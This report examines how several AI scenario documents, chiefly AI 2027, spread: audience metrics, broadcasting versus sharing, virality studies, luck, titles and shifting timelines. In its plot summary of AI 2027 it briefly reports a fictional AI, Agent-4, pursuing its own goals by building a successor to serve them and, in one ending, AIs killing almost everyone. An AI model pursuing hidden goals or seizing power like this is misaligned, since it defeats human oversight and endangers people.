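# How AI scenario documents were launched and designed to spread

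## The documents and what their audience figures measure

A scenario document is a long text that describes how artificial intelligence (AI) may develop, usually as a dated sequence of events. Most are debated briefly on specialist forums such as LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about advanced AI, and then get little attention. Since 2024, a handful have reached newspapers, trading firms and government offices. The five that stand out are *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027*, "Something Big Is Happening", "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" and *AI 2040: Plan A*. *Situational Awareness* is a manifesto and "Something Big Is Happening" is a personal essay, but this report counts them as scenario documents because they spread in the same way.

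Possible reasons for the documents' success include their titles, web design, launch-day press, timing, the videos that retold them, and luck. Weighing these reasons requires a rough idea of how widely each document spread, and the published numbers measure this less well than they appear to.

All five documents use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

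### The five documents

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a book-length series of essays, on his own website in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, gave its length as 50,000 words and 165 pages, in five chapters. Aschenbrenner (2024) extends past trends in computing power and algorithms and concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He expects AI to then automate AI research, achieve a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and produce superintelligence by the end of the decade. Much of the rest concerns the United States and China, and he predicts a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

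The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Five people wrote it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's text in a livelier style. *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. It presents this prediction through a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, with two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In the project's summary, *Our first project*, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows late that year. The text is 71 pages long, according to AINews' *AI 2027 Report Predicts Superintelligence, Global Upheaval Within Years*, but most people encountered it on a website built for it.

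"Something Big Is Happening" is much shorter, at about 5,000 words. Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, posted it on the social network X on 10 February 2026 as a warning to friends and family. It begins "Think back to February 2020" (reproduced in ma.tt, 2026), and the whole piece relies on this comparison with the last weeks before the Covid pandemic. Shumer claims that AI has already transformed his own work in software and will soon do the same to almost every other job done at a computer.

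Twelve days later Citrini Research, which writes for investors, and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" (2026) on the newsletter platform Substack. It opens with the disclaimer that it is "a scenario, not a prediction". It is written as a market memo dated 30 June 2028, when US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. AI's success causes the slump, because companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers then buy less, and companies that lose sales cut more staff.

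The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, by six authors, on 9 July 2026. It is 90 pages long, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, and comes with more than a dozen supplements. It is also written as a year-by-year story, but it is "primarily a recommendation". In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, let each other inspect their AI research, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

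### What each unit counts

A page view is one loading of a web page. Google Analytics, which many sites use to measure their traffic, includes repeated views of the same page in the total. Someone who opens *AI 2027* on Monday, Tuesday and Saturday adds three page views.

Counting unique visitors removes most of that repetition. George Mason University's *Google Analytics Definitions* describes the "users" figure as the number of unique visitors to a site over a given period. The software usually recognises a device or browser, so one person who visits on a phone and a laptop can still be counted as two users.

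Impressions are a much looser measure. An impression is one appearance of a post on somebody's screen, whether or not they click on it, and X displays the total as "views". According to X's *About view counts*, X counts a view when anyone who is logged in sees the post, including in search results or the main feed. Someone who sees a post on the web and then on a phone adds two views, and authors add to their own totals by looking at their own posts. X doesn't count views of posts embedded in other websites.

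A video view requires the video to play, but only briefly. SuperX, which sells software to X users, says X counts a view after two seconds of play with half of the player on screen. Other video platforms set their own rules.

Someone who reads all of *AI 2027* in three sittings on the same laptop counts as three page views or one unique visitor, depending on which figure the site's owners publish. Someone who scrolls past Shumer's post twice counts as two impressions. A ranking by raw numbers could therefore put either person first. Converting between these units would require knowing how often each person came back, and nobody has published that for any of the five documents.

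Audience growth can differ by measure even for a single website. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong and built the *AI 2027* site, reported that LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in earlier years but only about 65% more sessions and views. The average user therefore viewed roughly a sixth fewer pages than before.

### The headline figures

*AI 2027* has the best figures, because they come from the people who ran the site. A few weeks after the launch, the AI Futures Project wrote in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that almost a million people had visited. The team's next sentence mentions invitations to "something like a million podcasts", so the visitor figure is not an audited count. At the end of 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure gave a total of more than 9 million views, in a fundraising appeal in which it claimed about 30% of the credit for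 the project's impact. The appeal's word "viewed" most naturally means page views, which give a higher number than visitors. The visitor count covers only a few weeks and the view count almost nine months, so dividing one by the other does not show how often each visitor came. Lightcone's further estimate of 100 million people covers articles, videos and posts about the scenario rather than traffic to the site.

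Reported view counts for Shumer's essay vary with the date. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), a reposted column, put the count at 73 million on the morning of 12 February and warned that X's metrics are "not-always-reliable". The technology writer Om Malik found over 75 million later that day, in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, on om.co. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives more than 80 million, without a date. Malik's figure is the most useful because it is the highest that is dated and comes from someone who had just checked the count.

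The evidence for the Citrini essay's audience is weaker. The investment newsletter Baseline Crypto reported over 22 million views on X, while Linas reported 16 million in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The figures may differ only because one of them wrote earlier. Both figures are second-hand and exclude Substack, where the essay first appeared.

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2040* have no known public count of any kind.

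| Document | Figure | Unit | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | None found | – | – | – |
| *AI 2027* | Almost 1 million | Visitors to the website | First weeks after 3 April 2025 | AI Futures Project |
| *AI 2027* | Over 9 million | Views, probably page views | End of 2025 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| "Something Big Is Happening" | Over 75 million | Impressions on X | 12 February 2026 | om.co |
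| "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" | Over 22 million | Impressions on X | Undated | Baseline Crypto |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | None found | – | – | – |

The figures in the second column do not show that Shumer's essay had eight times the audience of *AI 2027*, because a view may mean only that a title passed across a screen, and one person can account for several views. Many writers at the time overstated audiences by treating views as people, readers or downloads. Fortune (2026) correctly reported more than 55 million views of Shumer's post, but its caption to his photograph said that "more than 50 million people" had viewed it. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equated 72 million views with more than a third of X's users, which would be right only if nobody had seen the post twice. Linas's newsletter turned the Citrini essay's 16 million views into 16 million people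 who "read it". Big Questions' *Something Big Is Happening*, the introduction to a podcast episode, said that people had downloaded Shumer's article 80 million times.

### How many people read to the end

Right after giving the figure of 75 million, Malik guaranteed that "very few people read the whole thing". He had no data, only his own experience of starting and stopping a dozen times before he finished.

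Estimated reading times support his point. At a typical silent reading speed of about 240 words a minute, Shumer's 5,000 words take about 20 minutes, which is a long time to pause while scrolling through a social media feed. The other documents take longer. A narrator at Askwho Casts AI took 57 minutes to read the Citrini essay aloud, and *Situational Awareness* would take about three and a half hours to read silently at the same speed as Shumer's piece.

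Almost no hard data exists on how many people finished these documents. For videos, X can show the owner of a post how many unique users played through each percentage of the running time. Its documentation lists nothing comparable for text, so Shumer himself may have no way of knowing how many people reached his last paragraph. Website owners can measure more. Google Analytics, for example, reports average engagement time, which is how long the page was in the foreground on a visitor's device. But there is no sign that Aschenbrenner or the AI Futures Project has ever released such a figure, and some related statistics would overstate how much people read. Google classes a session as "engaged" once it lasts ten seconds, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Google Analytics 4 Definitions Guide*, but that is only enough time to read about 40 words.

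The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Among the responses that the AI Futures Project collected after *AI 2027*, the writer Steve Newman disputed the assumptions of a technical supplement on how fast AI research would speed up. Another critic, Wei Dai, asked why an AI named Agent-4 did not fight back once its makers had caught it, a question that makes sense only to someone who has read far into one branch of the story. Below the launch post for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a commenter reported a probable typo in footnote 99. So each scenario had at least a few very thorough readers. But people who write to the authors are the ones most likely to have finished, so their comments don't show how many others stopped early.

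### Seen, read, or read by someone with power

When people say a document spread, they may mean that many people saw it, that many people read it, or that it reached people who could act on it. A document can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

*Situational Awareness* has no audience figure, yet it may be the most consequential of the five documents. Fortune described founders and investors urgently passing it around, and policymakers and national security officials circulating it as well. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund alongside the essays, and the fund grew to more than $1.5 billion. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had spent two years at OpenAI, told the magazine that he had pictured "some general or national security person" reading the essay and demanding action. A few hundred readers like that would barely change traffic statistics. Fortune's account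 rests on interviews with friends, former colleagues and investors, who may well remember the essay's success as more universal than it was.

Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the Citrini essay "gripped Wall Street". The trading firm Citadel Securities rebutted it within four days of publication. That rebuttal is better evidence of who read the essay than several million impressions would be, because somebody at the firm presumably had to follow the argument in order to attack it. Linas went further and credited the essay with an 821-point move in the Dow Jones index. That is much harder to establish, since many things can move share prices on any given day.

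The readers of *AI 2027* included Vice President JD Vance, and its authors clearly had people like him in mind when they wrote the sequel. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander says that the team took its ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because it worried that Washington policymakers would find them too strange. Kokotajlo told Axios for its *First look* (2026) that recommending the right policy was worthwhile "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

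## How a long text finds readers: broadcasting, sharing and luck

A document can reach a large audience in two ways. An outlet that already has an audience, such as a newspaper, a podcast or an X account with a million followers, can show it to many people at once, which researchers call broadcasting. Or readers can pass it on to friends and colleagues, who pass it on again. Both can make a text popular very quickly, though people tend to say that such a text "went viral", which implies that readers passed it on. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the Super Bowl, which attracts over 100 million viewers through a broadcast.

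The launch outlets for *AI 2027* deserve most of the credit for its reach if broadcasts brought in most of the people who saw it, but the text and the website deserve more if most came because readers shared it.

### A simple model

Duncan Watts, a sociologist, and Jonah Peretti, a founder of the Huffington Post and BuzzFeed, combined the two routes in one formula. Watts and Peretti (2007), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, start with a seed audience, the people who see something at launch. Call its size S. Each of these people brings in R new people on average, each of the new people brings in R more, and so on. The total is

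S + SR + SR² + SR³ + … = S/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1, so that each round is smaller than the one before. If R is above 1, each round is larger than the last and the audience grows like an epidemic until it runs out of people.

Suppose that 200,000 people see a scenario document at launch, and that each reader brings in an average of R new readers. If R is 0.2, the total is 250,000. If R is 0.8, the total is 1,000,000, and 800,000 of those people heard about the document from another reader. If only 2,000 people see a document at launch, an R of 0.8 brings the total to 10,000. It would need an R of 0.998 to reach a million.

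So a large launch and a text that people want to share multiply each other's effects, and it makes little sense to ask which one caused a big audience. Raising R also matters more when R is already high. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 14% to the total audience, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

In a longer version of the article, posted online under the same title, Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016) give figures for four real campaigns. Three used ForwardTrack, software that recorded who had recruited whom. In the fourth, an advertising agency bought all the Huffington Post's advertising space for a week and ran seven shareable ads.

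| Campaign | Seed | Total | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tide Coldwater detergent | 960,954 people | 1,001,633 people | 0.041 |
| Gun control petition | 22,582 people | 54,172 people | 0.583 |
| Hurricane Katrina benefit | 7,064 people | 30,608 people | 0.769 |
| Seven Huffington Post ads | 30,175 page views | 218,844 page views | 0.862 |

No ForwardTrack campaign kept R, the average number of new people each participant brought in, above 1. The detergent campaign reached by far the most people even though hardly anyone shared it, because Procter & Gamble had an enormous mailing list. The seven Huffington Post ads, by contrast, had very different results despite running in the same outlet in the same week. One collected 140,088 extra views, and none of the others got more than 14,000.

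The R values in the table are averages over a whole campaign, and the counts vary a lot from round to round. In the detergent campaign, every 100 people on the mailing lists recruited fewer than four others, while every 100 who came through a friend recruited about 14. Someone who hears about a document from a friend may therefore be more likely to pass it on than someone who saw it in a newspaper.

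The model leaves out several things that matter for documents about AI:

- Audiences overlap. Somebody who reads a newspaper story about a scenario, hears its authors on a podcast and sees their post on X is one person, but adding up the outlets' audiences counts them three times and makes S too large.
- R falls over time. The document becomes old news, and a new reader's friends have increasingly seen it already.
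- Broadcasts continue after launch. A television segment two weeks later creates a new seed audience, and anyone looking only at the final total could mistake its viewers for people who came through sharing.
- Platforms such as X decide who sees a post, so it can reach people to whom nobody sent it.

Real sharing is also messier than a series of rounds. In *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow*, Wu (2026) examined about 58,000 social media cascades, each made up of a post and all its reshares. Many had tight clusters, back-and-forth commentary and several separate waves.

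The makeup of the seed audience could matter as well as its size. *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions* (2026) describes simulations in which people often need to see something more than once before they adopt it. Most cascades died out near their starting point, but those that began with well-connected people were much more likely to become large. In *Seeding Viral Content*, however, Liu-Thompkins found that people with very many connections are not ideal seeds for viral videos, and that people with strong ties to the creator are better. She also found that a better message needs a smaller seed. Nobody has tested either idea on long essays, but Liu-Thompkins's result would favour launching to a loyal readership rather than to a larger group of strangers.

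### Broadcasts and long chains

Goel and his colleagues ran the best-known test of how popular things spread online. They collected tweets from July 2011 to June 2012 that linked to major news, video, image and petition sites, about a billion original postings in all. For each posting, they reconstructed a tree of who had reposted from whom and measured the average distance between pairs of people in it. That average is about 2 in a pure broadcast, where everyone reposts directly from one account, and much higher when a link spreads through a long chain of reposts.

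Almost nothing spread. The average cascade contained 1.3 people, including the person who started it, and only one in 4,000 reached 100 people. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012), an earlier study by the same group, found very similar patterns across all seven online domains it examined.

The most popular pictures and videos did not have longer chains than the less popular ones, as they should have if they had grown by word of mouth. Even those with 10,000 reposts or more typically scored below 3, barely above a pure broadcast. News stories scored about 3 at 100 reposts and just under 8 at the largest sizes. Petitions scored between 7 and 8 at every size, which Goel and colleagues attribute to a shortage of large accounts that share petitions. They concluded that the size of the largest single broadcast explains popularity better than the length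 of the chains.

They also simulated the spread of posts through a network of 25 million people in which a few had enormous followings. The simulations that best matched Twitter had an R of about 0.5. A post with such a low R usually dies quickly, but occasionally one reaches somebody with a huge following and becomes a hit without needing to pass a "tipping point".

If these results hold for long essays about AI, most readers of a popular one will have found it through a few big accounts or outlets. Even an unknown writer's post can spread this way if a celebrity reposts it. But longer chains of sharing are more plausible for an essay that argues for a policy than for a funny video, because such an essay has something in common with news stories and petitions. The study counted people who reposted a link, many of whom may never have opened it.

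The main challenge to this work is that Twitter's data linked each retweet only to the original post, so researchers had to guess the steps in between to build the trees (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*). Goel's team estimated that it identified the right source about 95% of the time, but wrong guesses could still make chains look shorter than they were.

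González-Bailón and her colleagues, some of whom worked for Meta, had direct records of who had clicked "share" on whose post. Unlike earlier researchers, they also knew how many people had seen each post. They studied roughly a billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. The 1.2% of these posts that got 100 or more reshares drew 54.5% of all views. Broadcasting again dominated, mostly through Pages, the accounts that celebrities, brands and news outlets use. Among the widely shared posts, 24.4% of those from Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 8.2% of those from ordinary users.

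Page posts and user posts were, however, about equally likely to reach a million views (1.8% and 1.9%). Posts that fact-checkers had rated false spread differently from other posts, through long, narrow chains of users. González-Bailón and colleagues think this was because Facebook penalised Pages and groups for repeatedly posting misinformation but did not yet penalise individual users in the same way. If so, the balance between broadcasting and sharing depends partly on a platform's rules, and results from Twitter in 2012 or Facebook in 2020 may not hold for X in 2026.

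Recent work on X suggests that large accounts still matter. *Attentional DoS* (2026) draws on 614,252 cascades in which accounts reposted the same post repeatedly. Who reposted mattered more than how many times they did it. Cascades tended to grow more than comparable ones only when the accounts reposting repeatedly were ones whose reposts usually get many reactions, and in some comparisons not even then. An author with a small following would probably gain little by repeatedly reposting an essay.

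### How X decides what to show

X released code for its main feed, "For You", on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Shumer posted "Something Big Is Happening" three weeks later. The feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from the rest of the platform. X says that a model derived from its chatbot Grok predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, and that a weighted sum of these predictions gives the post its score. X (2026) described the same basic design when it published an update in May.

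This makes broadcasting and sharing harder to tell apart. An early reader's reply to an essay may lead the system to show it to strangers, even though the reader never sent it to anyone. In the formula, R on X depends on the software as well as on the readers, and X can change that software overnight.

It is not publicly known whether X gives long posts special treatment. They may benefit from "dwell", roughly the time a user spends on a post. The newsletter Explained Without Fluff lists dwell among the reactions that X's system counts in a post's favour, along with replies, reposts and shares. An essay that takes 20 minutes to read could do very well on dwell time, but it could also do badly because most people who see it will scroll past.

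Older advice about X's algorithm is a poor guide to the current one. The code Twitter published in 2023 weighted one reply as heavily as 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* But the Knight First Amendment Institute warned, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, that platforms change such weights often. The 2026 system also works differently. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes X's statement that it has removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb, which leaves the model to learn what matters. Leibniz-HBI doubts, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, that releasing part of the code clarifies much, since Grok's exact role remains unclear.

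### What makes people pass an article on

Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, tested whether the emotions in an article affect how much people share it. Their software visited the *New York Times* home page every 15 minutes from 30 August to 30 November 2008 and recorded 6,956 articles, about 20% of which made the newspaper's most-emailed list. Assistants who did not know the hypothesis rated 2,566 of the articles for awe, anger, anxiety, sadness, surprise, interest and practical usefulness. The analysis controlled for the author's fame and for where and how long each article had appeared on the home page.

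An article one standard deviation angrier than average (angrier than roughly five in six) had a 34% higher chance of making the list, the same increase as from an extra 2.9 hours as the site's lead story. Awe and practical usefulness each raised the chance by 30% and anxiety by 21%, while sadness lowered it by 16%. Berger and Milkman argue that anger, anxiety and awe stir people up and so prompt them to act, while sadness makes them passive.

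Later experiments cast doubt on that explanation. In 2011 Berger reported, from a study of 40 students, that physically aroused people were more willing to share an article. *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?* describes two attempts to repeat this, with 111 and 160 students, and both found no effect. These studies tested arousal that had nothing to do with the article, so the pattern in the newspaper results still stands, but its cause is uncertain.

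Other research supports the broader claim that emotional language helps a text spread. An entry in FORRT's database of replications, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, records a successful 2025 replication of the finding that moral and emotional language spreads further, with an estimated effect of 13%. The evidence on good and bad news is more mixed. Berger and Milkman found that positive articles were more likely than negative ones to make the most-emailed list. But negative language makes people consume more news, and *Response to Replication Report of "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"* reports that this result held up in two direct and two conceptual replications. People may be more likely to open bad news than to forward it.

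These results suggest that the scenario documents had several features of widely shared articles. The Citrini essay's market crash resembles the articles that scored highest for anxiety in 2008, which had headlines about falling share and house prices. Superintelligence is an obvious source of awe, and a warning that your job is at risk is useful if you believe it. The documents' length also helped, since each additional thousand words raised an article's odds of making the list by about two thirds, even after the controls.

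But the average article was only about 1,000 words long, so that figure can't safely be extended to the 50,000 words of *Situational Awareness*. Every article also started on the home page of one of the world's most popular newspapers, so the study is evidence about R only for texts that already had a large S. When the researchers asked 343 readers who they had last shared an article with, 82% named a friend or relative and only 10% named a colleague. People who forward a document about AI to colleagues at a bank or a ministry may have different motives.

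I would add a more basic problem with emotion as an explanation.

Most writing about the dangers of AI is frightening, including the many posts that hardly anyone reads, so fear alone cannot explain why a few documents reached a wide audience.

### How much is luck

Some of the difference may not come from the texts themselves. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found a way to measure this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided everyone else among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every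 world.

This let the researchers see how the same songs did in eight separate worlds. A song's success varied considerably between worlds, so quality alone did not decide which songs won. The hits were also bigger than in the group that saw no download counts. Both the variation and the size of the hits grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality, which the researchers measured by a song's popularity in the group without counts, still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Researchers later got similar results with a noticeably different pool of participants.

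In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, the researchers falsified the counts to make unpopular songs look popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. X shows a view count under every post, and newspapers repeated the count for Shumer's essay, so its apparent popularity may have brought it more readers in the same way.

If the experiment's results hold for AI documents, a bad essay will rarely become a hit, but chance will partly determine which of several good ones does. If April 2025 could happen again, a different scenario might become the most popular. People will also find the winner's success obvious afterwards. Salganik and colleagues point out that when people copy each other, they seem to agree about what is good, and the hit's features then look like the reasons for its success.

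Professionals seem to be bad at predicting what will spread. Watts and colleagues describe a contest in which a roomful of experts failed to predict which of 60 websites designed to spread would get the most page views. They add that people who create one viral hit can rarely create another.

Songs are an imperfect guide to 70-page scenarios. A song takes only a few minutes to try, and the participants could not talk to each other, advertise or read reviews. Salganik and his colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which would leave more room for chance. But they gave every song an equal start, which the AI documents did not have. A former OpenAI researcher and a famous blogger launched *AI 2027*, and that advantage could make its success much less random than it was for 48 unknown bands. How much of success is predictable outside the laboratory remains unsettled.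 Martin, Hofman and colleagues argue in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* that this is partly because researchers have not specified the question well enough.

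## Titles, dates and the story form

The *AI 2027* team expected far fewer readers than they got. Eli Lifland, who wrote the first draft, put the response at about the 90th percentile of his expectations in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario. One of the authors explained elsewhere that the team had therefore spent more time on attracting readers to the text than on how a huge audience would interpret it. This helps explain the choice of title, which caught people's attention and later caused the authors a lot of trouble.

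### Choosing the name

The team held a survey to pick the title. Daniel Kokotajlo later reported that his first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He liked the first because it echoed "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post he had published without finishing the story. But the team's long discussions before the survey had convinced him that the title should be short and include "27".

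In hindsight, Kokotajlo thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" is the only alternative title that would have been better. He used it as an unofficial subtitle when the AI Futures Project posted the scenario on forums. Another participant in the discussion objected that it would have described the scenario poorly, because only about seven paragraphs describe superintelligence and almost everything else concerns how and when powerful AI arrives. The year would also have remained in the web address, because the one listed for this title in the survey contained 2027.

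We can only guess how much the title "AI 2027" added to its audience. One defender argued that no alternative would have got as much attention, but the survey recorded the team's preferences, and there is no sign that anyone tested the titles on people outside the team. A title clearly doesn't need a year to attract a large audience. Shumer's "Something Big Is Happening" has no year in its title and has the highest view count of the five documents. *Situational Awareness* has no year either, while "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" and *AI 2040* do.

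There is better evidence that the title affected what people talked about. Lifland told AXRP that the title helped make many readers focus on when AGI would arrive, more than the team had expected. He thinks this was partly good, because many people came away believing AGI could arrive soon, which was part of the message. Others focused too much on the exact year, or were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median forecast.

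### A story with a fork in it

The story in *AI 2027* begins in mid-2025, shortly after the document was published. Early headings, such as "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents" and "Late 2026: AI Takes Some Jobs", each cover several months. As events speed up, the headings become monthly, starting in January 2027.

The main character of AI 2027 is OpenBrain, a company the AI Futures Project invented to avoid singling out a real firm. Its American competitors are three to nine months behind, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain's AI systems are numbered, so readers can easily follow how far the technology has advanced. Agent-1 speeds up the company's progress on algorithms by 50% in early 2026, and Agent-2 triples it a year later. Agent-4 has goals of its own and tries to build a successor that will serve them.

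The story splits when OpenBrain's staff notice warning signs about Agent-4. Somebody quits and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. With China only a few months behind, a committee of company and government officials has to vote on whether to keep going or slow down. In the "race" ending they continue, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and humans keep control, though with a good deal of luck.

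The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first. It developed the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and scrapped and restarted it many times. Lifland gave AXRP several reasons for adding a second ending. The team wanted to work out what success would require, and had trouble writing a realistic version in which the world gets more than a few months to solve the problem. The team also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were, and thought that two endings would appeal to a wider range of people.

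Lifland argues that a story feels more real than an abstract argument and is easier to finish. He also gives much of the credit to Scott Alexander's rewriting, though Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others. This is plausible, but Lifland is judging his own team's work.

The livelier style may also have changed what readers took away. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* complains that the "techno-thriller content" about an arms race with China obscures the point about safety, so that only readers who already cared about AI safety would see it as the most important part of the story.

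### What a dated event gives a reader

In the late 2026 section of AI 2027, the stock market has risen 30% over the year and "there is a 10,000 person anti-AI protest in DC". These details are more specific than a claim that AI will enrich investors and provoke public unrest, so a journalist can quote them in a single line, a sceptic can bet against them, and anyone can check share prices at the end of December.

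AI Futures Project's *About Us* offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also invites people who disagree with a forecast to propose a bet. The team runs a four-hour role-playing exercise that starts in April 2027 of the story, just after OpenBrain builds an AI that can code better than any human. Congressional staffers and journalists have taken part.

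*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that supporters of such forecasts say dated milestones force critics to identify the step they find implausible. At least one critic did something close to that in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a hostile post about the scenario that put the scenario's year in its own title. The critic had imagined gloating at Christmas 2027 about being right, then realised that this wouldn't count without public predictions. One of the resulting predictions is that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself.

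The invented company and its numbered agents were also easy for others to reuse. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld keeps OpenBrain but gives it two strong rivals, each only a month behind, and works out how the story changes. But Lifland told AXRP that he was disappointed by how little high-quality work built on the scenario, especially given how much attention it got.

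Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* also gives dates, but it argues for them from past trends, chapter by chapter, and has no invented company or vote. Passing on its case means explaining why the trends should continue, whereas someone passing on *AI 2027* can just say what happens. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, retells the plot of *AI 2027* in a few paragraphs and keeps both the breakthrough of March 2027 and the final choice.

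Even so, founders, investors and officials passed Aschenbrenner's essays around without any of this. A story may help a document reach people who would never read 165 pages of argument, but it isn't necessary for reaching powerful people. The two documents also had different authors, launches and subjects, so comparing them can't show how much the story form helped.

### The most likely year and the median year

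Most of the argument about the title concerns the difference between the modal year, which is the single most likely one, and the median year, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. Her modal year, the most likely single year, is 2027. But she thinks there is only a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and her median year is 2029, when the total passes 50%. The modal year is often earlier than the median in forecasts of this kind, because AGI could be delayed by decades but can't arrive in the past.

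2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the project began. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the history of his and Lifland's medians for AGI:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

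Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* was published. Alexander mentioned this on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He said the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested readers treat the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning that only about one in five possible futures would go faster. Lifland later confirmed to AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

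Eight days after the launch, *Comments on "AI 2027"* (Randaly, 2025) called the name "very odd" because the authors' medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 or 2033. *Thoughts on AI 2027* said that nobody associated with the project seemed to expect events to move as fast as they do in the story, except perhaps Nikola Jurkovic, who had co-written the project's timelines forecast. Jurkovic replied that he didn't expect it either.

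The harshest criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. He wrote that he had looked at the title and seen the authors "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He expected the title to bring them some attention at first, then damage their credibility when 2027 came, along with that of people who had been more careful. He had not complained beforehand because he didn't expect it to make a difference.

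This surprised Kokotajlo. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice before settling on a title, and Kokotajlo was fairly confident that an objection before the launch would have changed the name. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone built the website, defended the title. He argued that people who think AGI is that close should say so loudly, both to convey the urgency and so that others can correct them if it doesn't happen. Another commenter wrote that if AI still looks like an ordinary technology at the end of 2027, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped.

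Kokotajlo and his co-authors are right that they never claimed to be confident about 2027. *AI 2027* stated from the start, in a footnote on its front page, that their medians were somewhat later, and Kokotajlo repeated this in interviews. But far more people saw the title than the footnote. One co-author conceded to a critic that focusing on 2027 may have been a mistake, and that the team should have made its uncertainty clearer or taken the time to set the story later.

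### When the forecasts moved

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", he added, "and now they are a bit longer still". His new estimate was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

To people who knew only the title, this sounded like an admission that the authors had never believed it. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied "bro what". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) listed *AI 2027* first, under a heading that went from 2027 to 2028 to 2030. It also quoted White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who wrote that "timelines keep expanding". Krishnan was writing about AI forecasts in general, but *AI 2027* had become the best-known example.

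On 22 November the AI Futures Project added a note to the scenario's introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, the team said that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

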